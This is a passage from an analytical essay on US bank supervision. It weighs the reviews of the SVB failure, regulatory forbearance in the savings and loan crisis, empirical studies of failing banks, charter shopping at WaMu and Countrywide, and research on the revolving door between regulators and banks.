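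Starling's second interim review also complicates the first. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), the review found that staff took substantial action but failed to fix the problems, and attributed this to the division of authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Of the four people who have served as vice chair for supervision or performed that role, three described its authority as executive and one described it as shared across a federation. The disagreement matters for a bank like SVB because the San Francisco Fed usually sought agreement from Board staff before changing the bank's ratings, though it could change them alone. It needed their approval for any enforcement action, since SVB had more than $100 billion of assets.

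### The dispute over the reviews

Both main reviews have credibility problems. In a June 2023 speech (Federal Reserve, 2023), Bowman objected that supervision staff had prepared much of the early work themselves, quickly and from a few unattributed interviews. Barr's report carried the Board's name, but she said the other members had no chance to contribute to it or review it before publication. The American Prospect (2026) defends the report, arguing that its reviewers had not been directly responsible for SVB and that a second review reached broadly similar conclusions.

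*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes Starling's first findings as largely a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. Bowman says the findings drew on the information available to examiners, surveillance specialists and senior officials. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several of SVB's independent directors spoke to Starling's founder, but several former Federal Reserve employees refused. That could tilt the account toward the bank's side.

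Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, calls the review a partisan attempt to rewrite history. In a June letter on the committee's website, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal point out that Quarles chaired a Starling report on bank supervision published in April 2026. He had also written an opening letter for the firm, taken part in one of its public conversations and given it an interview. The senators asked whether he had any financial relationship with Starling or any role in the SVB review. His public links to the firm do not establish either. Starling's founder says the firm's focus is "on facts, not politics".

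In its notice, the Federal Reserve defined the purpose of the review as finding the shortcomings in supervision that had kept the agency from acting. A review with that purpose is likely to find fault with supervisors, whatever it concludes about the rules.

The findings are also hard to check because the Federal Reserve did not release Starling's full report in September, and Starling said it could not share it without its client's permission. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, Warren cited press reports that Starling wanted to extend its contract to January 2027 and get help with legal costs if Congress questioned it. By early December 2026, Starling had completed two interim reviews, but no final report had appeared.

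### Was it knowing inaction?

Barr, the inspector general and Starling agree that supervisors identified serious weaknesses well before SVB failed and that their response did not fix them. The inspector general's dates show that supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. These facts hold regardless of who is right about deregulation.

Supervisors clearly met the first of the four conditions, having the relevant information. Examiners wrote about SVB's volatile funding in 2019, knew about its interest rate breaches, and saw the liquidity shortfall in July 2022.

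It is harder to show that supervisors understood how serious the danger was. Barr concluded that they "did not fully appreciate" SVB's vulnerabilities. The inspector general thought they had shared the bank's assumption that loyal customers would stay. Bowman's most quoted line is that staff "knew, or should have known" about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, which leaves open whether they actually knew. In October she said more firmly that officials had known for at least nine months before the failure. Yet supervisors rated SVB's liquidity satisfactory in August 2022, and according to Barr they did not treat interest rates as a material risk until late that year.

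Whether the third condition, a usable power, was met depends on whether "the supervisor" means an individual examiner or the Federal Reserve as a whole. The San Francisco team could not impose an enforcement action alone, but the Federal Reserve could have lowered SVB's ratings sooner, ordered it to correct the July breach, or issued a binding order. None of these steps would have required closing the bank.

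All four conditions hold for weak governance and poor liquidity planning. Supervisors described these problems as basic in their letters, had several ways to escalate, and took more than nine months to move from the first liquidity findings to a downgrade. The July shortfall is a slightly weaker case because supervisors saw the breach and could have acted, but misread what it meant.

Interest rate risk is different, because the best time to act came before supervisors fully understood the problem. At the end of 2021, SVB's unrealised losses on all its bonds were about $1.6 billion, so it could have sold many of them at a loss it could bear. A year later the losses were $17.7 billion, and an order to sell the bonds could have wiped out the bank's capital. Supervisors could still have pressed SVB to raise new capital and prepare to borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. SVB never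 tested that borrowing in 2022.

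## Forbearance: when waiting is defensible

Supervisors of a weak bank often face the dilemma that SVB's supervisors faced by the end of 2022. Acting may cause the bank to fail, but if they wait, it may recover or lose much more. Forbearance means knowingly postponing a measure that the rules or the firm's condition would justify. It is sometimes the right decision, and economists have argued about when it is justified since the 1980s, when American officials let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open.

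### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as long-term mortgages. Until 1989 they had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, and their own deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), according to the FDIC's history of the crisis.

Rising interest rates cut the market value of the thrifts' old fixed-rate mortgages, as they later did with SVB's bonds, but the thrifts' accounts did not show the loss. Even by those accounts, 415 thrifts reported being insolvent by 1982 (Kane and Yu, 1994, *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*). Many more would have been insolvent at market prices.

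The Bank Board cut the minimum capital requirement for thrifts from 5% to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982, and it let them report their capital under more generous accounting rules than other companies used. FINMA's 2017 concession to Credit Suisse had a similar effect on a single bank. Congress also passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let thrifts pay higher rates on deposits and move into new kinds of lending. Interest rates became much steadier after 1983, but by then many thrifts had made bad loans on commercial property. *The Economics of Bank Regulation* (Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, 1995) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimate that the failed thrifts may have owed as much as $200 billion more than they owned.

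The economist Edward Kane was one of the few who foresaw the crisis, according to the memorial page *Edward J. Kane*. He called insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies". *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987) describes forbearance as a "joint policy crime" by FSLIC, which put off closures, and Congress, which refused to give FSLIC the staff and money to deal with the insolvencies. The shortage of money is a partial defence for FSLIC, because an insurer that cannot pay depositors cannot fully use its power to close their bank.

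Kane argued that officials delayed because they had a personal interest in waiting. An official who closes a thrift has to admit that it failed under their supervision. If the official waits, the thrift may recover, or it may fail later, when a successor will take the blame. Kane and Yu argue that lenient accounting also spared FSLIC from recording its own losses, which protected its leaders' reputations and careers. The officials themselves said forbearance was an efficient way to help weak institutions recover. Either motive would have produced the same delays, so we can't tell from the delays alone which mattered more.

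### Gambling for resurrection

To see why waiting can be expensive, suppose a bank has assets worth 96 and insured deposits of 100. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurer repays the depositors and loses 4, and the owners get nothing.

The bank's managers would rather take a gamble with a 30% chance of adding 10 to the assets and a 70% chance of losing 8. On average, the gamble loses 2.6.

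| | Close today | Gamble succeeds (30%) | Gamble fails (70%) | Average if the bank gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 96 | 106 | 88 | 93.4 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Insurer loses | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8.4 |

The owners have nothing left to lose, so they prefer the gamble. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The gamble raises the insurer's expected loss from 4 to 8.4.

A supervisor near the end of a term may prefer the gamble too. Closing the bank is certain to put a failure on the supervisor's record. If the bank gambles, the chance of failure is 70%, and the failure may not come until someone else has the job. The insurer bears the extra loss.

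Waiting could make sense with better odds. The gamble makes money on average once its chance of success is above about 44%. But the insurer gains on average only if the chance is above 67%, because it bears the whole loss from a failure while the owners keep most of the gain from a success. Kane and Yu found the same imbalance among the thrifts, where the gains from recoveries went mostly to private owners.

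Zombie thrifts also weakened the healthy thrifts that FSLIC insured. They offered high interest rates to attract deposits, which forced healthy thrifts to pay more and reduced their profits.

### A regulator that cares about its reputation

In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor turned the argument about self-interest into a formal model. As Bhattacharya and colleagues describe it, the model has two periods and works roughly like this:

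1. A bank with insured deposits chooses how risky its first investment will be, and moral hazard tempts it to take too much risk.
2. The regulator can inspect the choice and ask the bank to change it. Outsiders do not know how good the regulator is at this.
3. The investment pays off well or badly, and the regulator sees how much capital the bank has left.
4. The regulator either closes the bank or lets it invest again. The best rule for society is to close the bank if its capital is so low that it would now choose a risky investment that loses money on average.
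5. Outsiders see what happened and revise their opinion of the regulator.

Closing a bank suggests to outsiders that the regulator missed a bad investment earlier, so a regulator that cares about its reputation leaves open some banks that it should close. Banks that are still healthy expect this leniency and therefore take more risk from the start.

The regulator in this model is neither corrupt nor ignorant, and it need not be near the end of a term. But the result depends on how outsiders assign blame. The regulator would have less reason to wait if they could watch its inspections, or if they punished a late and costly failure much more than an early one. Looking back in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor noted that regulators now have more ways to deal with a distressed bank, which makes it harder to keep this conflict of interest from distorting their choices.

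### Panic and recovery

Damage to a regulator's reputation can also hurt the public. In *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013), uninsured depositors cannot judge banks and rely on the regulator to keep unsound ones out. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors conclude that the regulator is worse at its job than they had thought. They then withdraw money from other banks under the same regulator, even those with no financial connection to the first, and some of these banks were worth keeping open.

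A regulator that cares only about the public may therefore do best to leave the weak bank open and keep quiet about it. In the example above, suppose that closing the bank, now or later, would also cause damage of 20 at other banks. Closing it today then costs 24 in total. Letting it gamble costs 8.4 plus a 70% chance of the damage, or 22.4 on average, so waiting is slightly better.

Morrison and White find that secret forbearance works only for a regulator with a middling reputation. A regulator with a strong reputation can close a bank without starting a panic, and one with a very weak reputation screens banks so badly that saving them has no social value. People are also less willing to deposit money in the first place if they expect the regulator to hide problems.

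Morrison and White point to Britain, where depositors ran on Northern Rock in 2007 after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it. HBOS and RBS later received secret support and suffered no such run. This is good evidence that announcing a rescue can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for their theory of contagion, because the depositors who ran were at the bank named in the announcement.

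Outsiders cannot tell a public-spirited regulator hiding a bank's weakness from a self-interested one protecting its own reputation. Morrison and White's defence of secrecy assumes that the regulator can be trusted. If its reputation is already weak, they recommend rules that prevent it from secretly helping weak banks.

The history of bank runs also weakens the panic argument. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) found that before deposit insurance, runs commonly brought down insolvent banks but rarely strong ones. Strong banks usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising capital or suspending withdrawals. *Failing Banks* (2026), by the same three economists, covered most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that even failures that involved runs were closely linked to weak finances. Panics can still bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived, as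 Tarullo thinks happened to First Republic, but fear of a panic is a poor reason to keep a typical insolvent bank open.

Another argument for waiting is that some banks recover. Kane and Yu cite a study of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982. By 1987, 68 of them were solvent again, 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still insolvent. Some of the 68 had recovered by raising outside capital, which a strict regulator would have demanded anyway.

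Studies disagree about whether forbearance raised the total cost of thrift failures. DeGennaro and Thomson followed nearly 1,000 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s, including those that later recovered. They found in *Capital forbearance and thrifts* that delay cost significantly more than prompt closure would have. Kane and Yu report the difference as $6 billion to $12 billion. But Benston and Carhill, who used data from 1985 to 1989, concluded that forbearance was profitable for taxpayers, partly because many troubled thrifts did not gamble. Kane and Yu used the same data and found that the cost of delay rose on average. The studies' different starting dates may explain some of the disagreement. If most of the losses had already happened by 1985, as another economist argued at the time, waiting longer would have appeared to add little to the cost.

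Economic theory does not settle the matter either. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe one model in which forbearance is never best and another in which it sometimes is, because owners may put in new capital and bankruptcy is costly. In a third model, closing a bank deprives its customers of useful services for a time, so the right rule is to close some insolvent banks but not all.

### What supervisors did at failing banks

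The thrift crisis was an extreme case, and post-mortems cover only banks that failed. A better test is to compare failing banks with survivors, as *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) does using confidential data on US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. The data cover more than 200,000 examinations and 17,000 enforcement actions at about 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed.

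Supervisors usually knew a failing bank was in serious trouble by its last year. Failing banks had an average CAMELS rating of 4.5 in that year, compared with 1.8 for survivors, and 87% of their ratings were a 4 or 5. SVB was unusual because seven months before it failed, its overall rating was still 2. The ratings could identify about 75% of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the others.

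Supervisors also responded, examining failing banks every 177 days on average in their final year, compared with every 420 days for survivors. They made banks admit losses, too. After an examination in its last year, a failing bank had a 30% chance of revising its reported capital downward. Federal agencies took public enforcement action against more than 80% of the failing banks before they failed, compared with about 35% of the survivors. The true figures are probably higher, because the data leave out actions by state regulators. Only about 25% of the failing banks faced prompt corrective action, the mandatory measures that Congress created in 1991.

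Officials usually chose when a bank would close. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks.

Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago, who discussed the study at a conference, is less impressed by the ratings because predicting failure a year ahead is a low bar. A standard accounting formula can predict bankruptcy that far ahead with 95% accuracy. Supervisors may give a bank a 5 only when its failure has become obvious, perhaps to protect their own reputations, and their enforcement actions may also come too late. The 80% figure does not rule out late enforcement, because it counts any action taken before the failure.

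### An experiment with strict examiners

Correia and colleagues measured the effect of stricter supervision by comparing banks whose examination schedules differed by chance. Many smaller state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones tend to give harsher ratings. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks happened to be due for a federal examination in the next 18 months. They looked similar to the other banks in size, capital, earlier ratings and bad loans, so later differences between the groups probably came from the examiners.

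| Outcome from late 2008 to the end of 2013 | Average | Effect of an early federal examination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's own | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Insurer's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | 9 percentage points lower |
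| Growth in lending | 14% | 5.8 percentage points lower |

The strict examiners made these banks recognise existing losses that other banks could leave off their books for longer, and banks with less capital on paper are easier to close. The July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* emphasises that closures depend on reported capital, which supervisors help to determine. Forbearance can therefore happen without anyone deciding to postpone a closure. If examiners don't press a bank to admit its losses, its reported capital may never fall far enough to force a decision.

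The results on how quickly banks failed and how much the insurer lost are less certain than the others because they rest on only 116 failed banks. Correia and colleagues estimate that closing banks sooner accounts for at most about a third of the insurer's saving. Strict supervision also made banks pay smaller dividends, which left them with more money, and it probably closed some banks that were in better condition.

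Those healthier banks complicate the case for strictness. About three more banks in every hundred failed after an early federal examination, so a similar number would apparently have survived at least until the end of 2013 under gentler treatment. The insurer lost less on each failure but had more failures to cover, so its total losses may not have fallen. Correia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether supervisors close too many banks or too few.

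Strict supervision also reduced lending. Some of the lost loans would probably have gone to borrowers who could not repay, but business lending fell too, and business loans defaulted less often than property loans. The effect on lending had disappeared by 2018. Temporary forbearance may therefore be useful in a deep recession, when businesses have few other places to borrow.

The experiment covered only banks with less than $10 billion of assets, and most failures in the wider data came from bad loans. The results are therefore weak evidence about a large bank with interest rate losses, such as SVB. As Tomy points out, the results also show that stricter supervision has an effect, but not that ordinary supervision is good enough.

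### Acting late and acting early

At most failing banks, supervisors lowered the rating, examined the bank more often and took public action against it. Complete inaction looks like the exception, so the data do not support the broad claim that supervisors see a bank in distress and do nothing.

Supervisors did much worse at spotting trouble early. Over the five years before they failed, banks had a rating of 1 or 2 about half the time. In conference slides on their study, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) describe the ratings as "reactive, rather than proactive". They tested how well different measures ranked banks by risk, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance. One year before failure, the ratings scored 96% and figures from the banks' financial statements scored 94%. Four to five years before, the ratings scored only 66%, compared with 78% for the financial statements.

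Loan growth was the most useful single warning sign at the longer range. A fast-growing bank can still slow down without admitting large losses, and its supervisor does not yet have to choose between closing it and letting it gamble. But such a bank may have good profits and a rating of 2. The study does not show how often supervisors tried to restrain one.

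## Competition between regulators

Regulatory competition is rivalry between authorities for firms that can choose, or threaten to choose, who oversees them. American banks can choose their supervisor and switch later, so a supervisor that is strict with a fast-growing, profitable bank may lose it. Countries can compete for an industry in a similar way, including for AI developers, but the evidence here comes from American banks.

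### How a bank changes its supervisor

A bank's charter is its licence to operate and determines who supervises it. A bank that swaps a national charter for a state one moves from supervision by the OCC to supervision by its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Until 2011, a bank could also become a thrift supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 in response to the savings and loan crisis. A bank in good condition does not need its current supervisor's permission to leave.

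The OCC gets almost its whole budget from fees on the banks it supervises, the OTS got most of its budget from fees on thrifts, and most state banking departments charge fees too. When a bank leaves one of these agencies, that agency loses income and some of its importance. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge banks for supervision, so they have less money at stake. As early as 1974, Arthur Burns, then chair of the Federal Reserve, complained that agencies were "sometimes played off against one another" (quoted in Rezende (2014), *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*).

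Many banks change charter for ordinary reasons, such as a merger or lower fees. The worry is that some banks switch to escape a strict supervisor, and that some supervisors are lenient with a bank to keep it.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift, had $307 billion of assets when it failed in September 2008. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) traces WaMu's supervision from 2003. WaMu was the largest institution the OTS supervised and supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income. Thrifts paid the OTS $267 million in 2008, so at those percentages WaMu's share would have been $32 million to $40 million.

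In 2005 WaMu's managers decided to move away from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages. They later estimated that the profit margin on a subprime loan, made to a borrower with a poor credit record, was more than seven times the margin on a fixed-rate one. WaMu also made many loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due each month and added the shortfall to the debt. By the end of 2007 the debt was growing on 84% of these loans by value. WaMu had made 73% of them without asking for proof of the borrower's income.

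OTS examiners recorded 545 findings at WaMu between 2003 and 2008, and many concerned how it checked borrowers. In 2005 they warned that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk". In 2007 they noted that WaMu had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers.

The OTS nevertheless gave WaMu an overall CAMELS rating of 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. Examiners told the inspectors general that it would have been hard to lower the asset quality rating while the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying. Under the agency's own guidance, profitable loans were not a sufficient defence if a thrift was taking a lot of credit risk.

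The OTS was also weak at following up on its findings. It relied largely on WaMu's own database to track whether the bank had corrected the problems. When examiners found serious problems in one part of the business, WaMu often replaced the manager and then asked for time for the new one to fix them.

The OTS never took formal enforcement action over the safety of WaMu's lending, although it issued an order about money-laundering controls in 2007. It took two informal actions, both in 2008. In February, after WaMu lost about $1 billion in one quarter, the OTS lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 and asked its board to pass a resolution promising improvements. WaMu's own regulatory relations officer drafted the resolution. Two regional OTS officials were concerned that it required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it anyway.

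The OTS then prepared a memorandum of understanding. WaMu pressed for a delay and persuaded the agency to drop an outside review of the board's oversight of the bank. The OTS signed the memorandum on 7 September 2008 and closed WaMu 18 days later.

### The FDIC asks for access

The FDIC insured WaMu's deposits, and in 2008 it estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the insurance fund. Until 2005 the FDIC also supervised a smaller bank with the same parent company, and the OTS routinely used FDIC examiners to help at WaMu. The parent then merged the smaller bank into WaMu, which ended examinations by the state of Washington and left the FDIC with a single dedicated examiner at WaMu.

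The FDIC needed the OTS's consent to send more examiners to WaMu. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank was already at heightened risk or deteriorating. The inspectors general called this requirement circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

Every year from 2005 to 2008, the FDIC asked the OTS to let its examiners take part in examinations of WaMu. In 2005 the OTS agreed but would not let the FDIC review the subprime lending of a WaMu affiliate. In 2006 the OTS refused, then relented after about two months. In 2007 it let the examiners in but did not allow them to read the home loan files, although the FDIC doubted that the OTS had reviewed those files properly. In 2008 the OTS objected that nine FDIC examiners was a lot.

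The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed internal documents and emails from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and Washington Mutual (WaMu). Its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that the OTS did not enforce corrections until WaMu was losing billions and that it had at times impeded the FDIC. Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, also cited evidence that the OTS considered its relationship with WaMu "collaborative", according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*.

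WaMu is a fairly clear case of knowing inaction. The OTS reported the bank's weaknesses year after year but did not use its enforcement powers in time. It is less certain that officials understood how bad the losses could be. The inspectors general thought that enforcement action in 2006 or 2007 might have reduced the losses, though they accepted that nobody can know whether it would have saved the bank.

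It is harder to show that fees were the reason. The inspectors general reported WaMu's share of OTS income but did not conclude that it had influenced any decision. The FDIC's behaviour also suggests that fees were not the whole explanation. It charged WaMu no supervisory fees and would have borne the cost of a failure. Its internal risk score for the bank began to worsen in 2004, but the FDIC agreed with the overall rating of 2 until 2008, for much the same reason the OTS gave, that the loans had not yet gone bad.

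The FDIC could have pursued its own enforcement action against WaMu in 2008, but it would normally have had to give the OTS 60 days to act and then ask its own board, which included the OTS director. FDIC officials decided it was easier to persuade the OTS to lower WaMu's rating to 4. The OTS agreed a week before the bank failed.

Fee dependence may explain more of the OTS's behaviour in those last months, when the losses were visible and it was still resisting a downgrade. But the OTS also resisted because it wanted to help the bank recover, while the FDIC wanted an early resolution to limit the cost of any failure. The inspectors general also found that the OTS took the FDIC's requests as a slight on its examiners.

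### Countrywide

In December 2006, Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender that WaMu's chief executive considered perhaps WaMu's strongest competitor, applied to turn its national bank into a thrift. The change would move the bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), along with the bank's parent company, which the Federal Reserve supervised. The OTS approved the application three months later, with numerous conditions (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007).

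Countrywide said it wanted greater efficiency and "a single primary" regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. HousingWire relayed a report that the OTS had less stringent capital requirements and that Countrywide's survival might depend on friendlier regulation. By January 2008 Countrywide had nearly collapsed and Bank of America was buying it. Countrywide would have made the same switch whether it wanted a single supervisor or a lenient one, so the switch alone is not enough to establish its motive.

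### The same bank under two examiners

Charter shopping only makes sense if some supervisors are more lenient than others. This is hard to test by comparing the ratings they give banks, because an agency that gives higher ratings may simply supervise sounder banks.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by using the alternation between state and federal examiners that Correia and colleagues later used in their experiment. The examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose the gentler one. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion of assets and a rating of 3 or better.

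Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners upgraded them more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners.

Competition for fees could produce this gap, since most state agencies charge banks and the two federal agencies do not. But Agarwal and colleagues favoured other explanations in a 2013 version of the paper. They thought state supervisors cared more about the local economy, which suffers if a bank has to cut its lending, and that the agencies differed in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, in which they included leniency by officials hoping for jobs at banks. An earlier draft, from 2012, had attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry. The gap is therefore much better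 established than its cause.

The draft also reports more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors. Leniency may have contributed to those failures by delaying corrections. But a weak local economy could make a state's supervisors more lenient and also cause its banks to fail, so the pattern does not prove that leniency caused the failures.

### What happens to a bank's rating after it moves

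Rezende studied banks that switched between national and state charters from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks with a rating of 3, roughly two thirds of those that switched got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about one third of those that kept their charter. Among state banks with the same rating, half of those that switched got an upgrade, compared with around a third of those that stayed.

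Selection could explain these figures. A new supervisor is supposed to turn away banks that seriously worry it, so the banks that manage to switch may be the healthier ones. Rezende used differences in fees to try to separate the effect of switching from this selection. New York's fees, for example, jumped when a bank passed $50 million of assets. A bank that passes such a threshold may switch to save money, whatever rating it expects. If banks that switch for this reason also get better ratings, switching itself is probably the cause.

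| | Chance of a rating of 3 or worse if the bank stays | If it switches: simple estimate | If it switches: estimate using fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank moving to a state charter | 12% | 5% | Almost zero |
| State bank moving to a national charter | 13% to 14% | 4% | Almost zero |

The estimates using fees are probably less reliable than they look. They hardly changed when Rezende used different sets of fees, which suggests that most of the difference from the simple estimates came from the assumptions of the statistical model. The main sample also covered only banks with $20 million to $500 million of assets, because fees matter less to larger banks. It therefore provides little evidence about a bank the size of WaMu.

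Rezende's data on failures are more persuasive because they test whether the ratings were deserved. If they were, banks that had switched should be no more likely to fail than other banks with the same rating. But among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50% more likely to fail. The ratings seem to have made these banks look safer than they were, though switching did not necessarily cause the failures.

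Colonial Bank looks like a case of deliberate charter shopping. It changed its main federal supervisor in 1997, 2003 and 2008, and failed in 2009. Before the 2008 move, the OCC was preparing to lower the bank's rating, and it believed the bank left for that reason.

A new supervisor can also rate a bank too generously even when it is not trying to attract banks. Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006 with a rating of 2, and an OCC official later said the agency had not known about some of the steps Vineyard's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 and kept its rating of 2 until the OCC's first full examination, when the OCC gave it a 5. That examination came 17 months after the previous one, although the limit was 12 months. The OCC had seen significant weaknesses at Silverton before accepting it, so missing information was only part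 of the problem.

The agencies have since made charter shopping harder. In 2009 they agreed that a bank's rating should stay in place when it switches supervisors, and that the new supervisor should reject a bank that faces serious enforcement action. Congress added restrictions in 2010. Most of Rezende's data come from before these changes, so the effect may be smaller today.

### After the thrift supervisor closed

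Congress also abolished the OTS, and in 2011 its thrifts passed to other federal supervisors. The economists João Granja and Christian Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* (2024) that supervision of these thrifts then became stricter, which supports the view that the OTS had been unusually lenient.

Granja and Leuz also found that these thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. The increase came mainly from thrifts with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors had pushed the thrifts to correct poor management and lending practices. Correia and colleagues found that strict examiners reduced lending after Lehman Brothers failed. The two findings can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a bank that is short of capital in a crisis may have to lend less when an examiner makes it admit losses, while a well-capitalised bank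 can lend more once it is better run.

The abolition of the OTS does not isolate the effect of competition, because the thrifts' new supervisors also had different staff, habits and expertise, any of which could have made supervision stricter.

### When choice is useful

One argument for letting banks choose their supervisor is that supervisors can be wrong. An agency with a monopoly can make pointless demands, examine banks too often or charge too much, and its banks have to put up with it. If they can leave, the agency has a reason to keep its costs down and explain its demands. Agencies can also specialise. One might know farm lending well, while another is better at helping banks manage complicated risks. A bank that moves to a supervisor that understands its business may get a better rating because the new supervisor is more accurate.

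Richard Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) that many changes of supervisor were harmless or beneficial. According to Rezende, Rosen's 2005 article on whether switching helped banks and society found that banks that had switched after 1991 were more likely to fail. Rosen cautioned that switching may not have caused this, because banks that switch may already differ from those that don't.

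Useful choice and a race to laxity should produce different patterns when banks switch supervisors. If banks are switching to supervisors that understand them better, their new ratings should predict failure at least as well as the old ones did, and the switches should come at all sorts of times. In a race to laxity, banks would tend to switch just before a downgrade or an enforcement action, the new supervisor would drop the old one's demands, and the banks would fail more often than their ratings implied. The failures in Rezende's data and the timing of Colonial's last switch both point to laxity, but Rosen's earlier results are a reason not to assume that most switches are like Colonial's.

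A supervisor that fears losing a bank may treat it so leniently that it never leaves. Studies of banks that switch can also miss this effect, which is the most important one, because they would count such a bank among those that stayed. The comparison would then make competition look less harmful than it is. A better test would be whether agencies are more lenient toward banks that pay a large share of their fees and could easily move. WaMu meets the first of these conditions, but it is only one bank.

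## Career incentives and capture

WaMu supplied more than a tenth of the OTS's fee income, but the examiners who inspected it did not earn more by keeping it under OTS supervision. Critics usually attribute individual officials' reluctance to act to capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees. An examiner may go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, or may have come to see the business as bankers do. But an examiner with no sympathy for the bank may also hold back for fear of their own superiors. Banning examiners from later jobs at banks, or moving them to a different bank every few years, would not remove that fear.

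### Hoping for a job at a bank

The movement of people between agencies and the industry, in both directions, is known as the revolving door. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The fear behind such a ban is a quid pro quo, in which an examiner is lenient now and the bank offers a well-paid job later. Under the rival theory, called "regulatory schooling", banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, so strict and expert examiners are the most employable.

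If banks reward lenient examiners with jobs, examiners should leave for banks most often when enforcement is slack. If banks instead hire examiners for their expertise, departures should rise when enforcement is intense, because that is when banks most need help.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested this using the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators, taken from CVs on a professional networking site. The sample covered state agencies and all the federal ones. About 10% of them moved between regulation and industry each year, and the flow had doubled since the financial crisis, as the economist Cochrane (2014) noted in a blog post on the paper. Across states, more people both entered and left regulation when enforcement was intense, though departures rose much less. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the pattern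 fits schooling rather than a quid pro quo.

The test is indirect because it counts job moves without measuring how each examiner had treated the future employer. Suppose banks hire 50 examiners in a year of lax enforcement and 80 in a strict year, and ten of them each year got the job by going easy on the bank. Departures would still rise with enforcement, and the count would not reveal those ten cases. The sample may also be skewed, since people who post their CVs online are probably more interested than others in changing jobs.

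In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) followed executives from 2001 to 2015 who had worked at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC or one of three securities and derivatives regulators. Of the 994 listed financial firms in their sample, 31% had at least one such person on the board or in upper management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a later study of the wider federal government.

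Shive and Forster found that on the day a firm announced it was appointing a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, and by 0.8% if the person joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Former regulators also earned more than comparable executives. Neither finding shows whether firms hire former regulators for their expertise or their influence, since firms would pay for both.

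In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator as an executive, its risk fell significantly, whether Shive and Forster measured it from market prices or from the balance sheet, and its risk management activity increased. The effect was strongest for people from the agencies that directly monitor firms' risk, and it did not appear at unregulated firms. A bank that hired an examiner only to reward past leniency would have no reason to become safer. But a bank that had already decided to cut its risk might hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire would not have caused the change. The result is also weak evidence of how the new executives had behaved as examiners.

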